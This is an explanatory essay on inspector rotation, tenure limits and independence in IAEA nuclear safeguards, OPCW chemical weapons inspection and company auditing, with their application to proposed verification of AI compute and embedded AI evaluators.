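# Inspector rotation and independence in arms control, financial oversight and AI compute monitoring

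## What rotation and independence are meant to prevent

Inspector rotation limits how long one inspector may deal with the same site, company or country. Inspector independence is broader and covers who may pay an inspector, who may choose or refuse one, and who may hire one afterwards. Nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons inspection, bank supervision and company audits all have rules of both kinds. In each field, someone has to act on a report about conduct that only the inspector has seen. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed international inspection of the data centres that train AI models, and AI companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its own staff.

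### Three parties to an inspection

An inspector examines the conduct of a state, company or site, called the inspected party, on behalf of a body that wants the truth but cannot look for itself, such as the member states of a treaty or the shareholders of a company. The inspector normally belongs to an inspectorate, the organisation that employs or directs inspectors. Economists call the body the principal, the inspector the supervisor and the inspected party the agent. Vafai (2017) traces the large literature on these three roles to two papers, by Antle in 1984 and by Jean Tirole in 1986.

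Tirole (1985) had made the argument more plainly in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, with a factory as one example. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner can't tell how many are faulty, so a production engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner can observe every payment among the three of them, the engineer gets a flat wage and gains nothing by lying, and the owner can dock the worker's pay for each fault. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can split the money the worker saves when a fault goes unreported, so the engineer reports as few faults as possible whatever the sample contained. In this simplified case the report is useless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

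Tirole makes clear that this last result is extreme. If the owner can later observe something that tracks true quality, even loosely, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover part of the information. A back-check applies a similar idea, using a second, independent measurement to test whether the first inspector reported truthfully.

The hidden reward is seldom money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole's examples include a foreman who protects his workers in return for their not making trouble, and officials who take jobs with defence contractors they used to deal with. The contractor can always say it hired the official for his talent, so even a visible reward proves little. Tirole also counts mutual affection and the fear of hurting someone face to face. He drew on earlier studies of French workplaces and American defence procurement, and on what he calls "casual empiricism".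 Although his model was precise, the evidence for it in 1985 was largely anecdotal, which left later experiments and field studies of rotation to test it.

An inspector can also collude by agreeing not to inspect. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish this agreement, made before any monitoring takes place, from an agreement to misreport what an inspection found. The difference matters in practice because an inspector who skips a building writes no false statement. A back-check may show that the inspector missed something, but it will rarely show why.

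### Four threats and the measures against them

Capture occurs when an inspector or regulator serves the interests of the party it inspects. It can happen in several ways, and a rule that prevents one often leaves the others possible.

Familiarity is the loss of scepticism that comes with long contact, even without a bribe or promise. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, defines the familiarity threat as the danger that a long or close relationship with a client or employer will leave an accountant "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". The usual remedy is site rotation, which moves inspectors to a different site, firm or country after a set time while keeping them in the same organisation. Tirole favours such moves for a different reason. Supervisors who have to switch agents fairly often have less time to collect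 hidden non-monetary rewards. His examples are the mobile corps of senior French civil servants and the anonymous referees of academic journals, who deal with an author only once.

Payment by the inspected party is a problem from the first day, whereas familiarity takes time to develop. Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation* illustrates this with company auditors. If an audit firm earns a profit of $10 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for ten years, $100 of profit depends on the client's goodwill. A rule that ends the engagement after five years halves that sum but does not eliminate it. The direct remedy is for a third party to assign and pay the inspector, so that the inspected party can neither reward a lenient report with more work nor punish a strict one. Control over assignment matters even where no fee is paid. Under the procedure called designation, for example,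 an inspectorate proposes named inspectors to a state, which can accept or refuse them.

A cooling-off period is meant to keep inspectors from being influenced by the hope of a later job with a party they inspect. For a time after leaving the post, they may not work for any such party. Rotation does not help with this, because an inspector can take the job once the posting ends, and rotation only makes it end sooner. The term also has other uses. IESBA's *The Restructured Code* applies it to the five consecutive years that an engagement partner, the individual in charge of a company's audit, must spend away from that audit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect an AI developer's intellectual property, where the rule serves the inspected party.

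Inspectors may also be loyal to a government, either the one under inspection or a rival that wants to learn what is at the site. The risk is clearest under secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee to the inspectorate and often goes on paying them. Employment rules address this risk by making the inspectorate the only employer and the only source of instructions, and disclosure rules address it by making former employers and financial interests known. Tirole's model also covers this kind of case. He notes that the principal and the supervisor can combine against the agent, and gives the police and the courts as an example. Some treaties don't require neutral inspectors. In party-on-party inspection, officials of one treaty party inspect another with no international body between them, and everyone knows whom they work for.

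IESBA groups these threats differently. Its self-interest threat covers both the fee and the hope of a future job, and it adds threats of self-review (judging one's own earlier work), advocacy (promoting a client's position) and intimidation. Intimidation matters most for inspectors whom a state can refuse. Self-review is a risk for outside experts who help design a safeguard and later judge it.

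### Measures that go by the name of rotation

People use the word "rotation" for rules that do quite different things.

| Measure | What it ends | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Site rotation | An inspector's contact with one site, firm or country | The inspector's job in the same inspectorate |
| Tenure limit | A person's employment by the inspectorate | Long contact with a single site before the limit |
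| Audit partner rotation | One individual's leadership of a company's audit | The auditing firm, its fee and the rest of the team |
| Audit firm rotation | The whole firm's engagement | The client's payment of whichever firm comes next |

A tenure limit, a cap on how long a person may work for the inspectorate at all, can work against the other safeguards. Inspectors who must leave after a few years have to look for their next job while still inspecting, and the industry they inspect may be the obvious place to look. In auditing, changing the partner is different from changing the firm. Lennox points out that junior staff and managers carry out much of an audit, so a new partner may inherit a team that has known the client for years. The opposite of rotation is the resident inspector, who stays at one site continuously. This allows daily observation but also brings daily contact with the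 site's staff.

### How long a relationship must last before silence pays

No court will enforce a bargain to hide a violation. Tirole argues that such bargains hold anyway because the parties expect to meet again, and that the longer they expect to keep meeting, the easier the bargain is to sustain. A small calculation illustrates this, using invented numbers that do not describe any real inspectorate.

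Suppose that a favour, such as leaving a violation out of a report, costs the inspector *c* now, mostly in the risk of discovery. In return the inspected party provides something worth *b* in each later period for as long as the two still deal with each other. After each period the relationship continues with probability *d*. The inspector can then expect to receive

*d·b* + *d*²*·b* + *d*³*·b* + … = *d·b*/(1 − *d*).

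Silence pays only if *d·b*/(1 − *d*) is at least *c*, that is, if *d* is at least *c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *c* = 3 and *b* = 1, the threshold is 0.75. An inspector with *d* = 0.9 gives up 3 to do a favour and expects 9 in return, so keeps quiet. With *d* = 0.5, the expected return is only 1, and the inspector does better to report. Since *d*/(1 − *d*) is the average number of periods still to come, the inspector keeps quiet only if the two expect to deal with each other at least *c*/*b* more times, here three.

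So no single rotation interval is right for every site. Inspectors need to rotate faster when the inspected party is more generous, because at *b* = 3 the threshold drops to 0.5, and a relationship that was too short to corrupt an inspector is now just long enough. Raising the inspector's risk deters collusion, as rotation does. If *b* stays at its original value and back-checks push *c* from 3 to 12, the threshold rises to about 0.92, and even the inspector with *d* = 0.9 has reason to report.

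The formula does not apply to a job promised for the end of the posting. If the job is worth 4 to the inspector, it outweighs a loss of 3 however short the posting was. The inspector would have to trust the promise, because the company gets its favour first. But the company has a reason to keep its promise, because it will go on dealing with the inspector's successors, who can see whether it did.

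Rotation rules often set a date for an inspector's departure rather than a probability of it. A fixed date weakens the exchange of favours without ruling it out. If both sides know which visit is the last, the inspected party has nothing more to gain by paying on that visit. The inspector foresees this and so has no reason to grant a favour on the visit before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier visit. Taken strictly, this would make even a thirty-year term safe, which is implausible. Tirole cites 1982 work by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showing that cooperation can emerge in games with a fixed number of rounds when the players lack full information about each other.

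### What rotation throws away

Over time, inspectors learn things about a site that a newcomer doesn't know, such as which door is normally locked, which log tends to run late and whom to ask about it. Tirole acknowledges this advantage. Much of the economics he was answering held that repeated dealings give the supervisor better information, and he observes that consulting firms, whose short contacts leave little room for collusion, often get only limited access to the facts. More time on site helps an inspector notice problems but makes the inspector less likely to report them.

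Lennox describes how rotation can weaken company audits. A new auditor is less able to judge whether a client's accounting choices are proper. An auditor who knows that the engagement will end soon has less reason to learn the client's business, and in the final year the firm may move its most experienced staff to clients it can keep. He also describes how rotation can improve audits. A departing auditor may work harder because a successor will scrutinise the work, and a newcomer may see problems that the predecessor missed. Lennox treats the net effect as an open empirical question.

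Charnock and colleagues count evaluators' familiarity with an AI developer's systems as a benefit, because it speeds up the investigation after an incident. IESBA treats familiarity as a threat, but it means familiarity with people. A rotation rule removes both kinds. How much knowledge is lost when an inspector leaves depends on where it is kept. Little is lost if the site's history is in files and sensor records that a successor inherits, but a great deal is lost if it is in one person's memory. Overlapping postings reduce the loss but require a larger trained staff.

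The favour calculation also suggests when rotation alone cannot work. With *c* = 3 and *b* = 1, an inspector is safe from temptation only if they expect fewer than three further visits. If the site takes five visits to understand, no schedule of postings will produce inspectors who are both competent and safe from temptation. The inspectorate then has to raise the risk of discovery or cut off what the inspected party can offer.

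### AI compute as a thing to inspect

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose to account for it because large-scale AI work takes thousands of high-end chips running for months, and because other inputs, such as electricity, have broader uses. The supply chain is also narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in chip production. They compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. The physical checks listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) are counting the chips against unique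 identifiers, looking for tampering, and comparing the building's power draw with what the declared chips should use. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further by requiring chips to be off where verification cannot give enough assurance, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms to confirm continually that they stay off. This duty could keep the same people in the same building for a long time. Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI, limited to large and visible facilities, that located those housing 15% of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Baker and colleagues describe verification as a task between a "Prover" and a "Verifier", but leave open which organisations should do the verifying, and so whom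 the inspectors would work for.

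## Nuclear safeguards: inspectors whom the inspected state may refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs its own inspectors to check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to nuclear weapons. These checks are called safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. Most of the agreements follow a standard text, INFCIRC/153. Under that text, the agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends, and the state can withdraw its consent at any time.

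### Recruitment, secrecy and training

Under Article VII of the IAEA Statute, staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", and member states promise not to try to influence them. IAEA staff regulations dating from 1959 also require each employee to swear or declare that they will act "with the interests of the Agency only in view".

The same article bars staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. INFCIRC/153 extends the duty to the IAEA itself, which may not pass what it learns through safeguards to any state, organisation or person, except staff who need the information and its Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency. Secrecy protects a state's companies from their competitors. It should also keep inspections from serving another government's intelligence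 service, as inspections in Iraq later did.

The Statute's hiring rules rank efficiency, technical competence and integrity above recruitment from a wide range of countries. Governments still kept some control over who became an inspector. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the Board decided in June 1961 that every professional-grade inspector would need its approval before the Director General, the agency's head, could appoint them.

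The IAEA's vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) requires a university degree and at least five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field. The successful candidate receives a 36-month contract and spends the first six months in a ten-module training course. Eleven new inspectors finished the course in the year to June 2025, and another 11 began it in March 2025. The IAEA also runs shorter courses for its safeguards staff. Member states provide nuclear facilities for many of these courses, along with some of their own people.

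Formal training takes six months, but Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) write in *IAEA Safeguards*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, that inspection takes years of experience on the job to master. Inspectors also take on responsibility for particular places. One may manage the technical information on a single facility, and another may coordinate the agency's evaluation of a whole country.

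### From proposal to withdrawal

The inspected state can veto an inspector's assignment to it, known as designation, but not the agency's decision to hire the inspector. Designation begins when the Director General writes to the state with an official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the official as an inspector for that state. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else.

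The standard text does not oblige the state to give a reason for refusing an inspector. Silence does not count as consent, because the Director General may designate only an official whom the state has accepted. An accepted inspector may still need a visa, which the state should issue "as quickly as possible". The agency gives notice before most inspections and includes the inspectors' names. The notice period is 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week for most others. The agency may make some routine inspections unannounced. With or without notice, the state may send its own officials to accompany the inspectors, provided that they do not hinder them.

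A designation has no expiry date, so an inspector can keep dealing with the same state for as long as the agency employs them and the state does not object. If the state objects at any point, the agency has to withdraw the inspector and propose a replacement, whom the state may also refuse.

The only check on this power is that the Director General can refer a state's repeated refusals to the Board, "with a view to appropriate action", if they would impede inspections. The IAEA text does not define how many refusals count as repeated or what action would be appropriate. The Board could also call on the state to take an essential and urgent step without delay. If it finds that the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report this under the Statute, which also provides for notifying the UN Security Council. None of these powers allows the Director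 General to send an inspector whom the state has refused.

A state can have legitimate reasons to veto an inspector. It may suspect that the inspector is passing secrets to a rival, or may have had trouble with that person before. Rockwood and colleagues cite a few inspectors who ignored a facility's safety rules or behaved combatively towards its staff. Without a veto, a state might also refuse to sign an agreement, and the designers of an "IAEA for AI" would face the same problem.

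Refusal is only one way to keep inspectors out. Rockwood and colleagues, citing the agency's annual safeguards report, write that 10% of states with agreements in force caused problems over visas for designated inspectors in 2017. The agency had few or no designated inspectors in roughly a quarter of states. Rockwood and colleagues call the reasons for these problems unclear. Some states may not know their obligations, so the figures are better evidence of how often the procedure fails than of how often governments deliberately obstruct it.

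### A rotation policy that works as a tenure limit

The IAEA's rotation policy is, in the terms used here, a tenure limit rather than site rotation. According to the agency's recruitment page, *Professional staff*, a first appointment typically lasts three years and the maximum is "normally" seven. The agency gives two reasons for the policy, neither related to familiarity or collusion: member states get their nationals back with new expertise, and the agency gets a steady supply of fresh knowledge.

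The rotation policy also serves other purposes. The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, has asked the Director General to use retirements and the rotation policy to hire more people from countries with few or no staff at the agency. Employment law also influenced the policy. In the 1990s several staff members appealed to the International Labour Organization when the agency did not extend their contracts. Although the contracts stated that nobody should expect an extension, the organisation found in several cases that after about seven years of regular extensions an employee could reasonably expect another. Rockwood and colleagues take this history from a 2012 study by Trevor Findlay, who wrote that Mohamed ElBaradei, a former Director General, formally introduced the seven-year rule in response.

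Rockwood and colleagues maintain that the limit is only a policy, not a formal rule. The agency first applied it to scientific staff and exempted safeguards inspectors, because they were expensive to train and it wanted to keep their long-term knowledge of the sites. It extended the limit to inspectors only in the decade or so before 2019. The policy remains looser than the fixed seven-year limit for chemical weapons inspectors.

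Rockwood and colleagues mainly object that a strict tenure limit wastes scarce skill. It makes good technical people harder to recruit and keep, and it drains the safeguards department of memory and expertise. They add that it can undermine inspectors' independence from national interests. They do not explain how, but the reason may be that any tenure limit makes inspectors look for another job. Since the agency expects them to take their expertise home, their next employer may well be their own government. They would then have an interest in pleasing that government, even though their oath forbids them to take instructions from it.

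Rockwood and colleagues also set out the case for the policy. Without a limit, some staff "retire in place", doing little while they block the promotion or hiring of others. Managers could instead extend contracts according to performance, but they would have to put poor performance in writing, and by most accounts the agency's managers seldom do. The report's other options are to give inspectors sabbaticals or to move them between posts inside the agency, which is the closest to site rotation.

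These arguments come from research and a two-day workshop whose participants included former safeguards staff. Rockwood and colleagues do not compare inspection results from before and after the agency ended the exemption. The loss of experience is plausible, but nobody has measured its effect on what inspectors find.

A seven-year limit is also an imprecise way to limit familiarity, because contact varies so much between sites. INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspection of a reactor at 50 inspector-days a year (one sixth of a "man-year" of 300 inspector-days). For a plant that handles substantial quantities of plutonium, or of uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly cap is at least 450 inspector-days and rises with the amount of material. An inspector may barely know a reactor's staff after seven years, but could get to know the staff of a large enrichment or reprocessing plant well in a single year.

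The policy is still in force, and the 2025 vacancy notice applies it to new inspectors. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), 83 of the 1,136 regular professional staff were on a final fixed-term contract on 1 June 2025, and another 277 were due to reach retirement age within seven years. These totals cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many inspectors have stayed past the normal limit. The agency also loses experience through retirement, and 30 of the 78 people due to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027 worked in the safeguards department. Tight budgets had also delayed hiring, and the agency had 199 vacant professional posts, up from 144 two years earlier.

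### Iran and turnover imposed by the inspected state

Iran has had a safeguards agreement in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. In 2010 it objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, told the Board he had learned of the decision "with great regret". According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*, he complained that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors with experience of its fuel cycle and facilities hampered inspections.

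On 16 September 2023 Iran told Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, that it was withdrawing the designation of several more inspectors. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, called them some of the agency's most experienced experts, with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", and said Iran had recently removed another. The September decision removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors designated for the country. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Grossi accepted that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the step, but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented, and said that it affected the agency's work "in a direct and severe way". He asked Iran to reconsider and asked to meet its highest authorities.

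By Iran's own account, it removed the inspectors in response to other governments' actions, and its reply did not accuse the inspectors of anything. Nasser Kanaani, the foreign ministry's spokesman, blamed the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had initiated a statement at the Board accusing Iran of failing to meet its safeguards commitments. He said that they had abused the Board for political purposes, that Iran had warned of the consequences, and that Iran's cooperation with the agency had grown that year. He also insisted on the agency's neutrality.

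When a state withdraws inspectors' designations, it causes turnover that works against the purpose of rotation. An inspectorate that rotates its own staff can choose the date, prepare a successor and spread departures over several years. Under withdrawal, the state decides who leaves and when, and it has most to gain by removing the inspectors who know its plants best. The rules provide no time for a handover. The agency can propose other inspectors, but a new recruit needs six months of training before the first inspection, and an experienced one still has to learn the sites.

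Referral to the Board was a weak remedy in this case because the Board was divided. Several governments had just used it to criticise Iran, while another group had signed a statement supporting Iran. A complaint about refused inspectors would also have gone to the body whose proceedings Iran gave as its reason for removing them.

The power to remove inspectors could also influence those who remain. The favour calculation in the previous section assumed that the chance of a relationship continuing, *d*, did not depend on what the inspector reported. Suppose instead that a state keeps lenient inspectors and removes strict ones, and that each period of the assignment is worth 1 to an inspector because the work is interesting or helps their career. With *d* = 0.9, a lenient inspector can expect future periods worth 9 in total, while a strict one can expect none, so an inspector would accept a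 risk with an expected loss of 3 to stay. The state would not have to pay or promise anything. Real inspectors are better protected than this, since they keep their salary and job when they lose a designation. No published evidence from the Iranian cases shows that anyone softened a report, and the 2023 removals followed a diplomatic statement rather than one inspector's findings.

How much the removals harmed verification is also uncertain. Grossi judged the effect severe, but he was a party to the dispute. Two thirds of the core group remained, but the inspectors Iran removed had done essential verification work at enrichment plants, where specialist knowledge matters most.

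In 2025 the question changed from which inspectors Iran would accept to whether inspections would continue at all. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in June, the IAEA (2025) decided by the end of that month to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. Iran's parliament passed a law prohibiting cooperation with the agency. According to VOV World's *IAEA pushes to resume nuclear inspections in Iran*, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that Iran remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but that cooperation needed a "new definition" that took account of its security concerns.

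In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections and notifications. Grossi said in a speech that month that the terms took Iran's concerns into account and were still in line with its safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors did return, and Grossi told the Board that by 19 November they had inspected many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected, but he wanted more engagement from Iran to restore full inspections (IAEA, 2025).

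Another war then interrupted that partial recovery. New military strikes on Iran had already begun when Grossi addressed the Board on 2 March 2026 (IAEA, 2026). On 8 June he spoke of the conflict's "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime" (IAEA, 2026). Designation matters little in such conditions, because a state can accept every inspector on the agency's list and still bar them from its sites by law, and the agency will not send its staff to a site under attack.

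### The dispute over objectivity

Section 1 described capture by the inspected party, but the agency's critics mostly fear influence from governments hostile to the inspected state. They suspect that these governments supply the agency's information and fund it, and so shape what it looks for. The dispute centres on the state-level approach, which the agency now uses to plan much of its inspection work.

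*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026) is an interview with Tariq Rauf, the agency's former head of verification and security policy coordination. Gevorgyan conducted it for the PIR Center, a Russian research institute on whose advisory board Rauf sits. Rauf explained that inspectors once worked facility by facility, checking that each declared plant served peaceful purposes. Around 2005, the agency began assessing each country as a whole. For early warning, its analysts ask what steps the country would have to take to build a weapon, which technologies it lacks, and whether it is trying to acquire them.

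In Rauf's view this made the process political, because the agency came to rely to some extent on intelligence from certain states. One government might report that another was buying equipment on the black market, on condition that the agency did not share the information with the accused state. The informant often wants to stay anonymous too. The accused state then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence or knowing who made the accusation, and the agency cannot independently verify the intelligence.

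Refusing all such information would also make hidden plants harder to find, because states do not declare them. Rauf would let the agency use intelligence, after detailed scrutiny, as grounds for asking questions, but would require other evidence before it went further. Physical samples can supply that evidence. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, so whatever first drew its attention to those places, its staff did not have to take a foreign government's word for what was there. Grossi presented this finding to the Board in a statement that described the agency's role as "impartial".

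The agency has responded to charges of bias in planning by standardising the method. Under a procedure it completed in 2024, analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate whether each would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material require more inspection. The analysts then set targets for detecting each step, and a team chooses inspection measures to meet them. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define a model secret facility with fixed processing times, so that analysts would not have to invent an estimate for each country.

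By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the procedure to 45 states. It judged the results consistent and reproducible, but this was its own assessment, and its senior managers, not outsiders, review each plan. For almost all of the 45, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. Standard steps reduce the room for favouritism, but they don't correct false information, so two analysts who start from the same bad information will reach the same bad conclusion. The 45 were also the easier cases, countries where the agency had already concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It was still adapting the procedure for the others.

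Funding could also affect the agency's independence. Under INFCIRC/153, a member state and the agency each pay their own costs, so inspectors do not risk losing a fee from the state if they are strict. But member states collectively fund the agency, and Rauf puts the United States' share of the regular budget at about 25%, plus large voluntary contributions. Russia and China pay much less. He thinks this "inevitably influences institutional dynamics", and he notes that American nuclear weapons laboratories funded early work on the state-level approach.

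Rockwood and colleagues raise a similar concern without singling out one country. For decades the safeguards budget has mostly risen only with inflation, while the amount of material to check has grown. Voluntary contributions help to fill the gap. A commission that ElBaradei appointed to consider the agency's future warned that such contributions reflect the donor's priorities and often come with conditions. Russia and China are among the 23 states that run support programmes for safeguards, so the agency does not depend only on Western governments. Both Rauf and Rockwood and colleagues describe donors' influence over which methods and equipment the agency can afford to develop, but neither gives an instance in which a donor's money changed a finding about a particular state.

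Rauf also defends the agency, and his defence carries weight because he criticises it elsewhere. He blames member states for much of the politics. At the Board, Western governments focus on what Iran withholds, while Russia and China focus on what it provides. States also helped draft the agency's powers and refused some that it requested. He concedes that many people thought ElBaradei's successor was too close to the United States, and that some evidence appeared to support them. He believes the agency has regained its reputation for technical independence under Grossi.

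Events outside the agency's control can damage that reputation. The IAEA issued a report on Iran on 31 May 2025, and attacks followed within two weeks. It issued another, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026), the next February, and new strikes came within days. Rauf rejects the inference that the reports served as grounds for the attacks. A government that draws that inference anyway does not have to prove it, because the designation clause lets it refuse inspectors without giving a reason.

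## Chemical weapons inspection: a seven-year limit and its exceptions

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits most of its professional staff to seven years' service. This limit is part of the OPCW's staff regulations, whereas the IAEA's similar limit is a policy that its managers can apply loosely. The OPCW has existed since 1997 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states that bans chemical weapons. According to the OPCW (2025), by July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in eight countries. They also visit chemical plants, many of them private, to check that nobody is using the plants to make weapons.

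### Why the states wanted no careers

The OPCW (2018) describes itself in its staff regulations as a "non-career organisation" and grants no permanent contracts. The member states adopted this rule in July 1999. A first contract normally runs for up to three years. Extensions depend on the employee's performance and on whether the OPCW still needs that person's particular skills, and under the regulations they become "progressively more difficult" to obtain. The Director-General, who heads the organisation, may exempt locally hired support staff and linguists. The Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, decides on other exceptions.

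The limit was mainly meant to avoid a permanent bureaucracy. According to CBW Events, which reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons, the stated aim was to keep the OPCW from becoming a career organisation. This made practical sense because the stockpiles would one day all be destroyed. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) describes a debate, already several years old by then, about whether the OPCW should shrink afterwards. An employer without permanent staff can shrink by letting contracts run out. Tying extensions to a continuing need also lets it replace specialists it no longer needs with people who have newer skills.

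The regulations also call for recruitment from as many parts of the world as possible. Each departure creates an opportunity to hire from a country with few staff, but does not guarantee it. In the OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010), the Director-General told member states that the limit had "no impact whatsoever" on the criteria for appointments. In February 2010, more than ten years after the states adopted the limit, the regional group made up of Western Europe, the United States and a few others supplied 39% of the 326 professional staff, while Africa supplied 11% and Latin America 6%.

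The limit's stated purposes did not include preventing capture, and neither the regulation nor the decisions that later loosened it mention familiarity, collusion or the hope of a job in industry. The limit may still reduce some of these risks, but like any tenure limit, it lets an inspector keep returning to the same plant or country until the seven years are up.

### The exceptions since 2014

The states have loosened the limit step by step, first for inspectors and then for other staff.

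| Decision | Who may stay or return | Longest extra service | Break required | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Former inspectors | Three years | One full year | 20% of inspectors |
| 2017, 2019 and 2022 | Former inspectors, including team leaders | Three years, once only | Any length | 20% of inspectors |
| 2023 | Serving staff | Three one-year extensions | None | 10 posts |
| 2024 | Former inspectors, including team leaders | Three years, once only | Any length | 20% of authorised inspector posts |
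| 2025 | Former staff | Seven years, once only | Normally three years | 20 posts |

A 2013 conference to review the Convention stressed the need to keep expertise in chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) therefore allowed the Director-General to bring back former inspectors only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available. The states called this an exceptional measure and said it set no precedent for most other staff.

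The OPCW soon came to depend on rehiring former inspectors. In the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017), the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states that oversees the organisation, called rehiring "a critical requirement" for continuity. It recommended replacing the one-year break with a break of any length, and the Conference renewed the power to rehire that November. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) kept the shorter break and also made returning inspectors responsible for training colleagues, contributing to technical databases and mentoring newer inspectors. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, a vacancy notice, makes such duties part of each rehired inspector's work plan.

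The next renewal, the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), responded to a shortage the states expected because 21 team leaders were due to reach the limit in 2023. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) continued the arrangement but changed the ceiling on rehired inspectors from 20% of inspectors in service to 20% of authorised posts, including empty ones. This allows more rehiring when the OPCW is short of staff. If an inspectorate had 100 posts and had filled 80, the old rule would allow 16 rehired inspectors and the new one 20.

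In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) also gave the Director-General power to keep current staff, including non-inspectors, beyond seven years. Each person may receive up to three one-year extensions. The Director-General must show that a particular function or project needs continuity, and the employee must have an outstanding record of conduct, performance and sharing knowledge.

The states had also discussed rehiring former staff other than inspectors that year, but could not agree. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) describes the talks, which the two chaired as the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama. The vast majority of delegations supported modest changes to the limit. Those that opposed rehiring pointed out that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors, and feared that rehiring other staff would further disadvantage under-represented regions.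 If most former staff come from regions that already supply most employees, rehiring them leaves fewer posts for newcomers from elsewhere.

New Zealand and Mexico raised rehiring again in a paper circulated at their request in November 2024. The Conference left the matter to the Executive Council, and in March 2025 the OPCW (2025) allowed the Director-General to open a limited number of posts to former staff. Former employees must compete with other candidates, and the Director-General must consider geographical and gender balance. The Director-General can also waive the usual three-year break to attract more applicants. Someone rehired under the decision could serve for a total of 14 years, twice the original limit. The decision allows only one return, to keep the OPCW a non-career organisation, and rules out any further extension. The Council will review this arrangement in 2027, while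 the power to extend contracts and the rehiring of inspectors are due for review in 2026.

Gordon and Ward Neiman report that during the 2023 talks, supporters of these changes, including several delegations and the OPCW's own staff, pointed to other non-career bodies with looser limits, such as the IAEA and the organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The test-ban organisation also normally limits professional staff to seven years, but can keep people longer to retain essential expertise. Its example is useful for comparing employment rules but of little help in assessing inspectors. Because the treaty has not entered into force, the organisation mainly runs a network of monitoring stations and has never carried out an on-site inspection under the treaty. Its staff therefore have few of the repeated dealings with an inspected party that make familiarity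 a concern.

The exceptions may create a new weakness. Under a strict limit, a person in their seventh year has nothing to gain from pleasing managers. Now the Director-General can offer some of them another year or a later return. An inspector who hopes for either has a reason not to upset the Director-General or a member state whose goodwill the Director-General needs. There is no evidence that this has affected a report, and the ceilings keep the number of such offers small.

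### What the limit costs

In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular term, including the 21 team leaders. The OPCW recruits and trains inspectors in groups, so they tend to leave in groups too. A steadier intake would spread out the departures, but the inspectorate would still lose experienced people. If it hired evenly and everyone stayed the full seven years, one inspector in seven would leave each year, and the average inspector would have three and a half years' experience. Filling a fifth of the posts with people in their eighth to tenth years would raise that average to only about four and a half.

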